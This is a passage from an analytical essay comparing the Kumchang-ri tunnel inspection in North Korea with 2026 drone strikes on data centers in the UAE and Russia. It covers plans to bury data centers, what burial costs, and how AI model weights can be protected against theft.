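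Several signs suggested a reactor. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites had photographed pipelines and tunnels there in 1989, the military crew that built Yongbyon was working at the site, and the dams could have been part of a cooling system. South Korean reports put the excavation at 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*. But that much rock could come from a single chamber 74 meters long, wide and high, or from four kilometers of tunnel ten meters wide and high, and a large reactor would fit only in something like the chamber.

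Joel Wit, the State Department official who later led the American inspection team, recalled in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019) that the Defense Intelligence Agency was almost alone in finding the evidence damning, while the Central Intelligence Agency and others called it circumstantial. The Defense Intelligence Agency may have had doubts at first. A week after the leak, one source said its experts thought the tunnels might serve an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear program, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998).

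Officials were also inconsistent in public. In November Charles Kartman, the American envoy, said there was "compelling evidence" that North Korea intended the site for nuclear-related activities, according to CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*. That same month the White House (1998) said it had suspicions but "not conclusive evidence."

By then the suspicion had political consequences whether or not it was right. North Korea had fired a three-stage missile over Japan on 31 August, and members of Congress were threatening to stop paying for the fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million, but the president could spend it only if he certified that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the 1994 agreement. He would have had trouble certifying that without access to Kumchang-ri.

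North Korea had not announced the site before American satellites found it, but it had no clear duty to. The Agreed Framework banned new graphite-moderated reactors (the Yongbyon type) and related facilities, but not tunnels. North Korea's silence therefore counted against it less than Iran's silence about Fordow did.

### North Korea's reasons for digging

North Korean officials first said the tunnels were for storing food, according to NTI. Later they said only that the site served national security and was not nuclear. In March 1999 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that, because of the "acute military situation," his government built "all sensitive important objects underground in different parts of the country," including Kumchang-ri (Nautilus Institute, 1999). The change of story looked bad, but a government trying to hide an ordinary military site might also have lied at first.

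North Korea faced a real enough threat of air attack to explain its tunneling. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea who had made 13 trips to the country, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that its military leaders remembered the intense American bombing of the Korean War and had put many factories and most military installations underground. While living at Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996, he heard blasting inside a nearby mountain, and North Koreans told him that the construction in the area was meant to protect the nuclear center from American Tomahawk missiles and F-15 fighters. At the resort of Myohyang-san, he saw thousands of workers tunneling into a mountain to build an exhibition hall for gifts to Kim Jong Il. Because North Korea tunneled for so many purposes, a tunnel was very weak evidence of a reactor.

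Quinones was less convincing when he reported that he had flown close to the suspected site in 1997 and noticed nothing unusual. He took its location from the *Times*, which placed it about 40 kilometers northeast of Yongbyon. Later accounts put it to the northwest, so he had probably flown over the wrong valleys.

The dams and electric substation at Kumchang-ri suggested that North Korea expected the site to need water and power. A reactor would need both, but so would many factories. No American agency ever publicly identified the site's intended use.

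### Bargaining over access

In November 1998 North Korea refused to open the site without compensation. It wanted as much as $300 million if the American suspicions turned out to be unfounded, according to The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to \`reactor'*. The United States refused to pay. The offer suggested that North Korea expected the Americans to find nothing, since it would have received no money if they had found a reactor. But the offer proved less than it seemed to, because North Korea could have removed any evidence before letting them in.

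By January 1999, Kim Gye Gwan, the chief North Korean negotiator, was suggesting that the Americans could give "some political, economic benefit in other form," according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 January 1999* (1999). North Korea also reportedly asked for a million tons of food. The two governments reached an agreement on 16 March. In the *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999), North Korea promised "satisfactory access," with a first visit in May and more visits to remove American concerns about the site's future use. The United States promised "a step to improve political and economic relations." This was a pilot project run by American charities to grow more potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*.

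Each side described the bargain differently. The North Korean spokesman said the Americans had agreed to pay an "inspection fee." An American spokesman said the United States had rejected a demand for a large cash payment and other attempts to link payment to access. Some press reports mentioned a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons of food, while the administration insisted it gave food only on humanitarian grounds.

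Critics had good reason to doubt that. On 17 May, the day before the American team set out, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced 400,000 tons of food aid. One contributor to the Nautilus Institute's *Response to Haksoon Paik's Essay* joked that the visitors were welcome guests who had paid a huge admission fee to see an empty tunnel, and that North Korea hoped American satellites would find another attraction every year.

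The annual food totals make the price of the visit look smaller. The 400,000 tons brought American food aid for the year to 600,000 tons, up from 500,000 in 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. NTI values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded, but most of that food would probably have come anyway. At the same value per ton, the increase over 1998 was worth about $50 million. The aid was humanitarian, since North Korea was in a famine, but it probably also made the visit easier to arrange. The sarcastic contributor still had a serious point, because a government that gains something by opening an empty tunnel has a reason to dig another.

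A senior American official said that satisfactory access depended on the number and length of visits and the restrictions on them. The Americans did well on all three at Kumchang-ri, but the agreement covered no other site. It was also a private arrangement between two governments. Japan's prime minister, Keizo Obuchi, said his country had a "profound interest" in the site and would like to check it for itself, but the visiting team was American.

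### Inside the tunnels

Before the team left, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts briefed it on the evidence, including estimates of the size of the underground space based on the volume of the dirt piles. They ended by showing the team a plastic scale model of the mountain, with a peak that came off to show a nuclear reactor in a cavern.

The North Koreans suspected that the visit was a spying mission, and they were partly right. Wit wrote that intelligence analysts dominated the team and traveled on new diplomatic passports that fooled nobody. Talks on the ground rules almost collapsed because the North Koreans thought a laser device for measuring the tunnels was meant for gathering intelligence. One night soldiers at the site heard beeping from the American equipment locker and accused the team of hiding a transmitter, but the cause was a dead battery.

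According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team had fourteen members and worked at the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. After a tour with the local official in charge, they spent two days underground, crossing the tunnels repeatedly on a route they chose in consultation with the North Koreans. They measured and videotaped every underground area of the main complex and saw no sign that North Korea was concealing any part of it. Excavation was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and nothing indicated that equipment had been installed.

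The department praised North Korea's "good cooperation," but Wit recalled that on the last day soldiers caught an analyst sketching some wooden barracks, which were off-limits. They marched the team into a conference room and held it there, with bayonets visible through the windows, while Wit argued with a colonel. Foreign Ministry officials helped resolve the standoff. The Americans left their notebooks behind but kept the videotapes and other data on the tunnels.

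On 25 June the State Department published its conclusions:

- The site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, either finished or under construction.
- The size and layout of the tunnels made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially one of the Yongbyon type, and they were not well designed for reprocessing.
- Because the underground space was large, it could support such a facility later "with substantial modifications."
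- "At present," the site did not violate the Agreed Framework.

A second team visited in late May 2000, reported unhampered access, and found the tunnels still empty and unfinished, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

### What an empty tunnel could settle

Wit had predicted this result seven months before he saw it. In October 1998, while on leave from the State Department, he wrote in *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* (Kim, Cleveland and Wit, 1998) that press reports suggested the work was just beginning and might take five to eight years. He expected that a visit would show only a big hole in the ground, and that North Korea would use it to deny the reports. He wanted the right to visit at least once a year.

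Visitors in 1999 should have expected to find an empty tunnel whether North Korea was planning a reactor or a warehouse, so the emptiness alone proved little about its plans. The shape of the tunnels was stronger evidence, because a government planning a reactor would seldom come close to finishing an excavation that could not hold one. Suppose a government planning a reactor would produce such a layout 10 times in 100, a builder with some other purpose would do so 80 times in 100, and an observer initially thought the two explanations equally likely. The measurements would then lower the probability of a reactor plan from 50 percent to about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why measuring the tunnels was worth the dispute over the laser.

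Skeptics argued that North Korea had had time to prepare for the visit. When the two governments announced the agreement, Henry Sokolski, a critic of the administration's policy, said that North Korea had had almost a year to "clean out" the site, CBS News (1999) reported. Others pointed out that satellites had detected more vehicles and people there before the visit. At the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 28 May, spokesman James Rubin denied that North Korea had deceived the United States. He said that construction had not reached the stage at which anyone would expect equipment. The Americans had also been watching the site by other means.

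Rubin's reply is convincing about machinery. Workers can carry crates out of a tunnel, but removing a reactor or a reprocessing plant would leave foundations, pipe openings and cut rock, and the team found almost nothing but bare rock. The reply is less convincing about intentions, since North Korea could have dropped or changed a plan after the leak by altering some drawings. The U.S. State Department did not claim to have ruled this out, and at its *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 23 June, Rubin said that "suspicions remain." He had already told reporters that the department was less interested in what North Korea said the tunnels were for than in what they could be used for.

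Rubin argued that the return visits would discourage North Korea from putting a nuclear plant in the tunnels later. Wit wrote that converting the tunnels would have taken years, so a yearly visit would have caught the work well before any reactor could run.

A North Korean major later claimed that the tunnels vented fumes from an underground uranium mill at Mount Cheonma, about 30 kilometers away. The claim reached the South Korean press through a translated Chinese report, and it is hard to see why anyone would pipe exhaust that far.

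North Korea risked little by opening Kumchang-ri. The American measurements and videotapes could have helped a bomber, but the tunnels held nothing worth bombing. Fordow, by contrast, was a nearly built enrichment plant when inspectors entered it in October 2009. Iran has never let inspectors into Pickaxe Mountain. A visit there would be much riskier for Iran if the halls hold centrifuges or uranium than if they are empty, so its refusal is some evidence that they are not empty. A single visit would also reassure Iran's rivals less than it reassured the Americans in 1999. A reactor takes years to build, but Iran could set up the few centrifuges it needs to finish enriching its 60 percent uranium between annual visits.

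### The problem of the false alarm

The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker* (1999), written by nine Republican members of the House of Representatives, puts the number of underground structures in North Korea at about 8,000. Suppose one of them hides a reactor, and that dams, power lines and large heaps of rock appear together at 90 percent of reactor sites but at only 1 percent of ordinary ones. About 80 ordinary sites would then show all these signs, and a site that showed them would have about a 1 in 90 chance of being the reactor. Analysts had more evidence than this at Kumchang-ri, including the Yongbyon crew, but the Defense Intelligence Agency seems to have given too little weight to how often North Korea digs.

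Arms Control Wonk's *Hot Dam(n)* describes a later false alarm about a supposed North Korean enrichment plant. A large flow of water from under a mountain looked suspicious, but tunnels and diverted streams are common in North Korea. Analysts need to know what is normal in a country to recognize unusual activity there.

The United States responded to this alarm by negotiating rather than bombing. Quinones thought the leaker wanted to frighten the public into a harder policy toward North Korea. The resulting dispute nearly ended funding for an agreement that was keeping Yongbyon shut. The visit gave North Korea a propaganda success. Its state news agency said on 7 June that the "empty tunnel" had shown the suspicions of hard-line members of Congress to be "totally unfounded" and had embarrassed the United States, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits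 North Korea* (1999).

The visit did not persuade the administration's critics, and some of their other suspicions were more serious. Sokolski had pointed to reports that North Korea was working on centrifuges, which would let it make a bomb without a reactor, and that the Pentagon wanted to see 12 other sites. That November the House group cited "significant evidence" of undeclared nuclear weapons work, including efforts to acquire enrichment technology. The Clinton administration planned to inspect other suspicious sites, according to Wit, but those visits never took place after George W. Bush became president. The 1994 agreement collapsed, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

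## Data centers hit in war, and plans to bury them

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and in October Ukrainian drones struck data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. Officials in the UAE and Russia then began to discuss putting data centers underground. Any such tunnels are still only proposals, but the reason for them is plain, whereas American analysts who could see a tunnel at Kumchang-ri had to guess the reason for it.

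### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Iran answered the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Early on 1 March, drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

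AWS divides each region into "availability zones," groups of data centers meant to fail independently so customers can keep running if one goes down. This works for a fire or a local power cut, but much less well against an enemy who can reach every zone in a small country. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it was destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

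On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups or copies in other regions.

At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon, and Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) did not confirm it. But during March the Revolutionary Guards listed possible targets, including cloud sites that Google, Microsoft and Oracle run in Israel and several Gulf states. They also named the Emirati AI company G42 and 17 American companies, including Meta and Apple, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. The lists show that Iran regarded data centers as targets, though they do not prove what the first drones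 were meant to hit.

### Stargate UAE: the threat and the redesign

G42 was building a campus in Abu Dhabi more valuable than anything Iran had hit. The UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025, was to cover 26 square kilometers and have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, which is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project with American partners. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was due to start up its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

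In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under attack.

Reuters spoke to six people, all unnamed, for *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), published on 11 September. They included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives whom the planners had briefed. Their accounts varied in how definite they were:

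| Change to the project | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A network of sites across the UAE instead of one campus | Four sources | Likely |
| Some facilities underground | The same sources | Under consideration |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Two people | Under consideration |
| Drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Three sources | Going into the redesign |
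| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling | One source | Likely |
| First phase goes ahead, with some protection from air attack | Two people | Expected |

G42 did not confirm any of this. It told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards, which could mean anything from very little change to a complete redesign. Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. On 26 October G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was still linking his export ambitions to a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

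G42 has a commercial reason to sound calm. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The sources may also have wanted to reassure investors that somebody was dealing with the danger. The safest reading is that officials are seriously studying dispersal and burial, but that there is no public evidence they have decided to bury anything.

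### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

On 8 October Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Yandex's largest data center, at Sasovo in the Ryazan region. It stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that Britain has sanctioned for its role in Russia's defense industry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not determine whether the drones were aimed at the plant or the data center. Within three days drones also struck Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir. Half of the company's six data centers had then been hit, which leaves little doubt that they were the targets. Later that month Ukraine hit a Sberbank data center under construction, one owned by the social network VK and one run by the Federal Tax Service.

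Ukraine's strikes on data centers interrupted payments, taxi services and online shopping across Russia, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Data centers are softer targets than oil refineries because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage.

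Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* also notes that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers in the preceding weeks. Russia therefore helped create the threat it now cites, as Iran did through its nuclear work.

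People in Russia's data center industry had been discussing the inevitability of attacks since late summer, the BBC found. On 6 October, a deputy digital minister urged companies to move computing power beyond the Urals, where he said nobody had yet attacked. About two thirds of Russian data centers are in the Moscow region and St. Petersburg, according to UA.News' *The son of an FSB general makes a living* (2026), which relays the BBC's findings. Yandex regularly practiced shutting down one site and rerouting its traffic, but it lost three sites in four days.

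Ukraine suffered less from the same kind of attack because much of its digital infrastructure runs on AWS, which can move services to another country, and because Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied states. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. After the strikes, Russian businesses looked for backup capacity in Kazakhstan and Belarus because Russian cloud providers were already using nearly 90 percent of their capacity, according to UA.News' *Russian businesses are urgently seeking overseas data centers*.

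### Mines, bunkers and camouflage

The Russian proposals reached the English-language press mostly through summaries of two newspaper reports. The first is Kommersant's, of 25 October, titled *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА для участников рынка ЦОДов*. The digital ministry had approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three categories:

- **K1:** strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more.
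- **K2:** sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry, where an outage could last four hours or more.
- **K3:** corporate data centers whose loss would mainly hurt their own users.

Underground or bunker sites are preferred only for K1. The other two categories can stay in ordinary above-ground buildings, and planners should consider how close a site is to the border, airfields, fuel plants and transport hubs. iXBT's *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026) reports that the ministry confirmed it had finished the document.

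The recommendations include making existing sites harder to spot from the air and adding layered defenses, including reinforced walls and jamming. Operators had already started hanging anti-drone nets, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*.

In the second report, Vedomosti's *«Ростелеком» займется строительством подземных дата-центров* (2 November 2026), a senior manager at Rostelecom, the state-owned telecommunications company, said it was working on underground data centers. A source close to the talks said Rostelecom was discussing one with the mining company Norilsk Nickel. The manager described three levels of protection: keeping copies of the data at a reserve site, spreading computing over distant sites, and putting data centers underground for the most serious threats. Norilsk Nickel did not answer the newspaper's questions,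 and Rostelecom's data center subsidiary declined to comment, according to Inc. Russia's account of the report.

Norilsk Nickel would be a useful partner because it has power stations, gas fields, spare generating capacity and long experience working underground. But neither company has announced a site, a contract or a date. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, has since said that companies should move underground rather than abroad, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*.

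Ilya Seredyuk, governor of Kemerovo, a coal-mining region in Siberia, proposed a cheaper plan in mid-October that would put data centers in worked-out open pits. He said a pit 300 meters deep could hold a building of 10 to 16 stories, cooled by mine water. Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that the plan included green parks on top as camouflage. But a pit has no roof, so a drone can dive into it. The parks are mostly meant to hide the building, which would be safe only if enough material covered it.

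### What burial costs

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites estimates from Larry Hall, whose Kansas company Survival Condo sells bunkers. Hall said a new underground data center hardened against nuclear attack costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States. That is twice the cost of building above ground, and difficult terrain in the Middle East could raise it further. At $2,000 per square foot, a shelter the size of an average data center, about 100,000 square feet, would cost $200 million before energy, cooling and servers. Hall estimated that building it would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site.

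Russian estimates are lower because they compare whole data centers of equal capacity, while Hall compares only the shells. The consultancy iKS-Consulting puts a modern surface data center in Russia at 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt of computing load. Denis Patrikeev, a consultant there, thinks a comparable underground site costs 30 to 40 percent more, according to CNews' *«Ростелеком» будет строить под землей дата-центры с защитой от внешних угроз* (2026).

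| Form of protection | Estimated cost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective structures on a surface site, Russia | 1.26–1.43 billion rubles per MW | 5–10% |
| Underground site, Russia | 1.56–1.82 billion rubles per MW | 30–40% |
| New bunker, United States, shell only | over $2,000 per square foot | about 100% |
| Existing 54,000-square-foot bunker, United States | about $830 per square foot | not given |

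The ruble totals come from applying Patrikeev's percentages to the iKS-Consulting average. The last row is the cheapest facility Hall's firm had priced, at $45 million. That price may help explain why planners like disused mines and Cold War bunkers, where the digging has already been paid for.

Whether the extra money is well spent depends on what the building holds. As a rough rule, burial pays for itself if

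reduction in the chance of losing the site × value of everything lost > extra cost of burial

Suppose, as an invented example, that a building costs 100 and burying it adds 35. If only the building is at stake, burial has to cut the chance of losing it by 35 percentage points over its life to pay for itself. Few owners outside a war zone would expect so large a cut. If the building also holds computers worth 200, a cut of about 12 points is enough. Because its chips are expensive, an AI data center gives its owner a stronger commercial reason to dig than an ordinary data center does. Lost business during a long outage would strengthen the case further.

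Owners worried only about data can protect it much more cheaply by copying it. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep duplicates in other regions, and the Gulf strikes supported his view. But a spare set of 100,000 chips would cost far more than a data backup. Chips can be moved, however. Yandex's three supercomputers were all in the data centers that Ukraine hit, and the company says they were undamaged and it has moved them to new sites.

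The independent Russian expert Artem Semenikhin forecast that buried data centers could meet 1 to 3 percent of Russian demand by 2031, with five to ten sites of 5 to 10 megawatts each. That comes to 100 megawatts at most, half of what Stargate UAE was due to switch on in its first year. The 5-gigawatt campus is at least 50 times the size of the Russian forecast, so Russia's plans are not evidence that AI infrastructure can be buried on the Gulf's scale.

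### What stays at the surface

Burying a data center protects its servers, which are the most expensive part, but an attacker can still target the electricity, cooling and communications it needs from outside. Andreas Krieg of King's College London said of surface sites that an attacker can disable a data center without destroying its servers.

The power supply is the hardest part of a data center to hide. At full capacity, the Emirati campus could draw as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That requires large power lines, transformers and substations, nearly all of them in the open. Israel bombed such equipment at Natanz in June 2025. A builder can put batteries and generators underground, but generators need fuel and air, produce exhaust, and are practical for hours or days rather than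 months.

Heat makes a data center harder to bury than a bunker full of people. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which would soon ruin them in a sealed cavern. Removing a megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 liters a second. A 10-megawatt site needs about 240 liters a second, which a wet mine might supply, and cool rock helps a little. A 1-gigawatt site needs about 24 cubic meters a second, the flow of a small river. In the UAE, which is mostly desert, operators would have to recirculate the water and release its heat to the air through cooling towers or fans, which have to stand outside.

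Most of the extra costs the Russian engineers list are for connections to the surface. Builders have to line and waterproof the excavation, then install mine ventilation, gas monitoring, lifting gear, emergency exits and underground fire suppression, and run power cables and optical fiber down from above. The air shafts and entrances are weak points, as they were at Fordow. A good design can add shafts and bend the tunnels, but each extra shaft costs money and gives an attacker another target to find. Yevgeny Virtser, who runs a Russian engineering company, thinks underground data centers are unlikely to become popular because sites must be geologically stable and within reach of power and communications.

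Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection has to extend to the substations, cable routes and undersea links that keep a facility running, and to every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). On 21 October a Revolutionary Guards official, Yadollah Javani, said Iran could target seven major internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*. If its cables were cut, an intact underground data center would be of limited use to customers, though it could go on training a model as long as it had power.

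### Does the threat explain the plans?

Both countries face attacks on data centers, so they have a stronger case for hardening than Iran had when it dug at Natanz. At that time, the only precedents were raids on reactors. Most of the plans also suit the weapons being used. Nets, concrete and jamming are sensible defenses against drones with light warheads. Burial goes beyond what those drones require, but Iran also fired missiles at the Gulf, and Semenikhin said burial can protect against some of them.

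Russia would rather bury data centers than copy data abroad, as Ukraine does, partly because the government wants data to stay inside the country. On 2 November President Putin signed a decree that loosened this policy slightly by letting a commission, in consultation with the security service, approve the use of foreign data centers. The decree also ordered private operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for the state. The drone threat that Russia gives as its reason for burial is real, but companies would have much less need to put servers underground if they were free to rent them abroad, which would be cheaper.

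Officials are considering the UAE's mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. That choice wouldn't show whether the UAE had something to hide, since any planner would put the most valuable material in the safest place. Putting the military's computing under rock would also make it a legitimate military target of some importance, which might attract attacks on the power lines it shared with civilian users. Spreading the 5-gigawatt campus over the country would suit cloud services better than training one very large model, because the chips in a big training run exchange results constantly and work best close together. If the UAE splits the campus, that would be mild evidence that it cares more about surviving an attack than about training the largest models.

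### Disclosure and access

The UAE announced its campus at the start, including its size and partners, and withheld only the location. That secrecy was a normal precaution, unlike Iran's silence about Fordow, and it failed within a year. Russia has been fairly open about the kind of site it wants underground, though camouflage is meant to stop outsiders from recognizing individual sites. If either government builds a cavern for military computing, it probably won't say where.

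Nobody has a right to inspect AI data centers comparable to the IAEA's right to inspect nuclear sites. The United States has a good deal of insight into Stargate UAE, because Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and OpenAI work on it and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. But the United States is friendly with the UAE. Iran has no access, and no sensible Emirati official would grant it any, because it has published a map of the site to show that it can find its targets. An inspector from a neutral body would raise the same worry as one at Pickaxe Mountain, that the layout might reach an attacker. Access that would reassure a rival is therefore close to impossible to grant in wartime.

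### How adversaries read the plans

Iranian state-aligned media treated the redesign as a victory. The *Tehran Times* article *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) cited Reuters but presented its claims as more certain. Reuters' sources had said that the campus would likely be split up and that officials were considering mountain sites. The *Tehran Times* reported that the UAE was already "abandoning plans for a centralized campus" and that military and government data "will be buried inside disused mines and subterranean mountain vaults." Reuters had mentioned disused mines only as something other countries use. The *Tehran Times* quoted G42's assurance that work was on schedule but dismissed it.

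The article concludes that the UAE made itself a target by hosting American forces, and that no air defense can protect what it builds beside their bases. It does not suggest that the Emiratis were burying computers to hide a weapons project or to prepare for something worse. Iran objects to the bases and the American companies. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in October that data centers and AI facilities could become targets if war resumed. He argued that no arrangement could permit attacks on Iran's economy while the infrastructure behind those attacks stayed immune, according to Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*.

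Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran makes such threats so that Gulf governments and company executives will press Trump not to attack. The data centers are useful to Iran as hostages, much as Jervis described city populations under mutual deterrence, and burying them would weaken Iran's leverage. Iran could then have a reason to oppose hardening even though it does not fear the AI inside. The effect would be small, since Iran can still threaten oil facilities, ports and cables, and there is no sign that the redesign changed its plans. Iran did widen its threats in October, but The Straits Times linked this to Iranian leaders' belief that a new American campaign would need a stronger response than before.

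Ukrainian outlets also accepted Russia's stated reason. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* presented the plans as a consequence of the strikes and noted that Russia's centralized network is hard to protect. It added that the attacks could set back Russian AI and affect military technology. That gives Ukraine a reason to keep attacking before Russia moves any data centers underground. Ukraine struck the tax service's data center in October, though it would probably have done so anyway.

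Neither case involved the fear that matters most for frontier AI, that a rival will pull ahead. Nobody bombed a data center to stop its owner from doing so, or objected that burying one would let its owner do so unhindered. A Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China, and Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips that export controls make hard to replace. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, said the strikes had set the country far behind in the AI race, but it was not among the leaders before them. The UAE mostly hosts American systems, and Iran is not competing to build better ones. If Stargate UAE were finished under a mountain and training models for an American company, China might object that burying it helped the United States pull ahead, but in 2026 the site was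 unfinished and stood on open ground beside an air base.

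## Theft and terrorism as reasons to fortify American AI sites

The largest American AI data centers stand on open ground, far from any war, and their owners worry mostly about spies, dishonest employees and people with explosives. An American official who wanted to fortify one could make the same case as Iran's 2009 letters about Fordow, which cited growing threats and a right to protect sensitive sites, and the official would have good evidence for the threats. But Iran was justifying a plant deep inside a mountain, and thieves and terrorists give an owner almost no reason to build that far underground.

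### Keeping a thief from copying a model

The debate about theft took shape in 2024, when Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. They asked who might try to copy a model's weights and how to stop them. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with vast resources. The methods include stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products and getting physical access to the machines, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

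The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a state's hackers have made a priority target. The speaker added that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, outside the data center. The first improvement for such a laboratory would be a rule about laptops.

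The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in May by a group that had worked with frontier laboratories and government partners, is meant to "plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions." It adds requirements to the catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Operators would keep model weights on a network with no outside connection, inside "weight enclaves" that run only the software they need. Each enclave would stay within a single facility, and hardware at its boundary would limit how fast data could leave.

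That speed limit works by simple division:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ fastest rate at which data can leave

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, the same theft takes about 185 days, which gives the operator time to notice. The limit still protects the weights after a thief has broken into the computers, and it works as well in an ordinary warehouse as in an underground site.

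The standard's physical requirements start from American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle secrets. Those rules cover walls, doors, locks and alarms, and rooms that meet them exist in ordinary office buildings. Physical security also has to deal with emanations, the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off and a nearby spy might record. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations outside classified work. Rock would weaken these signals, but so would a metal lining in the walls, at far lower cost.

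Fortifying a data center cannot protect everything worth stealing. In a follow-up report, RAND researchers concluded that the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress are far harder to contain than model weights. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and an engineer can memorize a training method and carry it out of a secure building.

Companies would struggle to reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, argues that it requires air-gapped facilities (ones with no outside network connection) at secure locations, physical isolation and help from counterintelligence agencies. It also argues that the market will provide too little of this security, because each extra layer costs a company much more while most of the benefit goes to the country. A secure location could be a military base or a remote valley, and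 the argument does not require it to be underground.

### What the government and companies have announced

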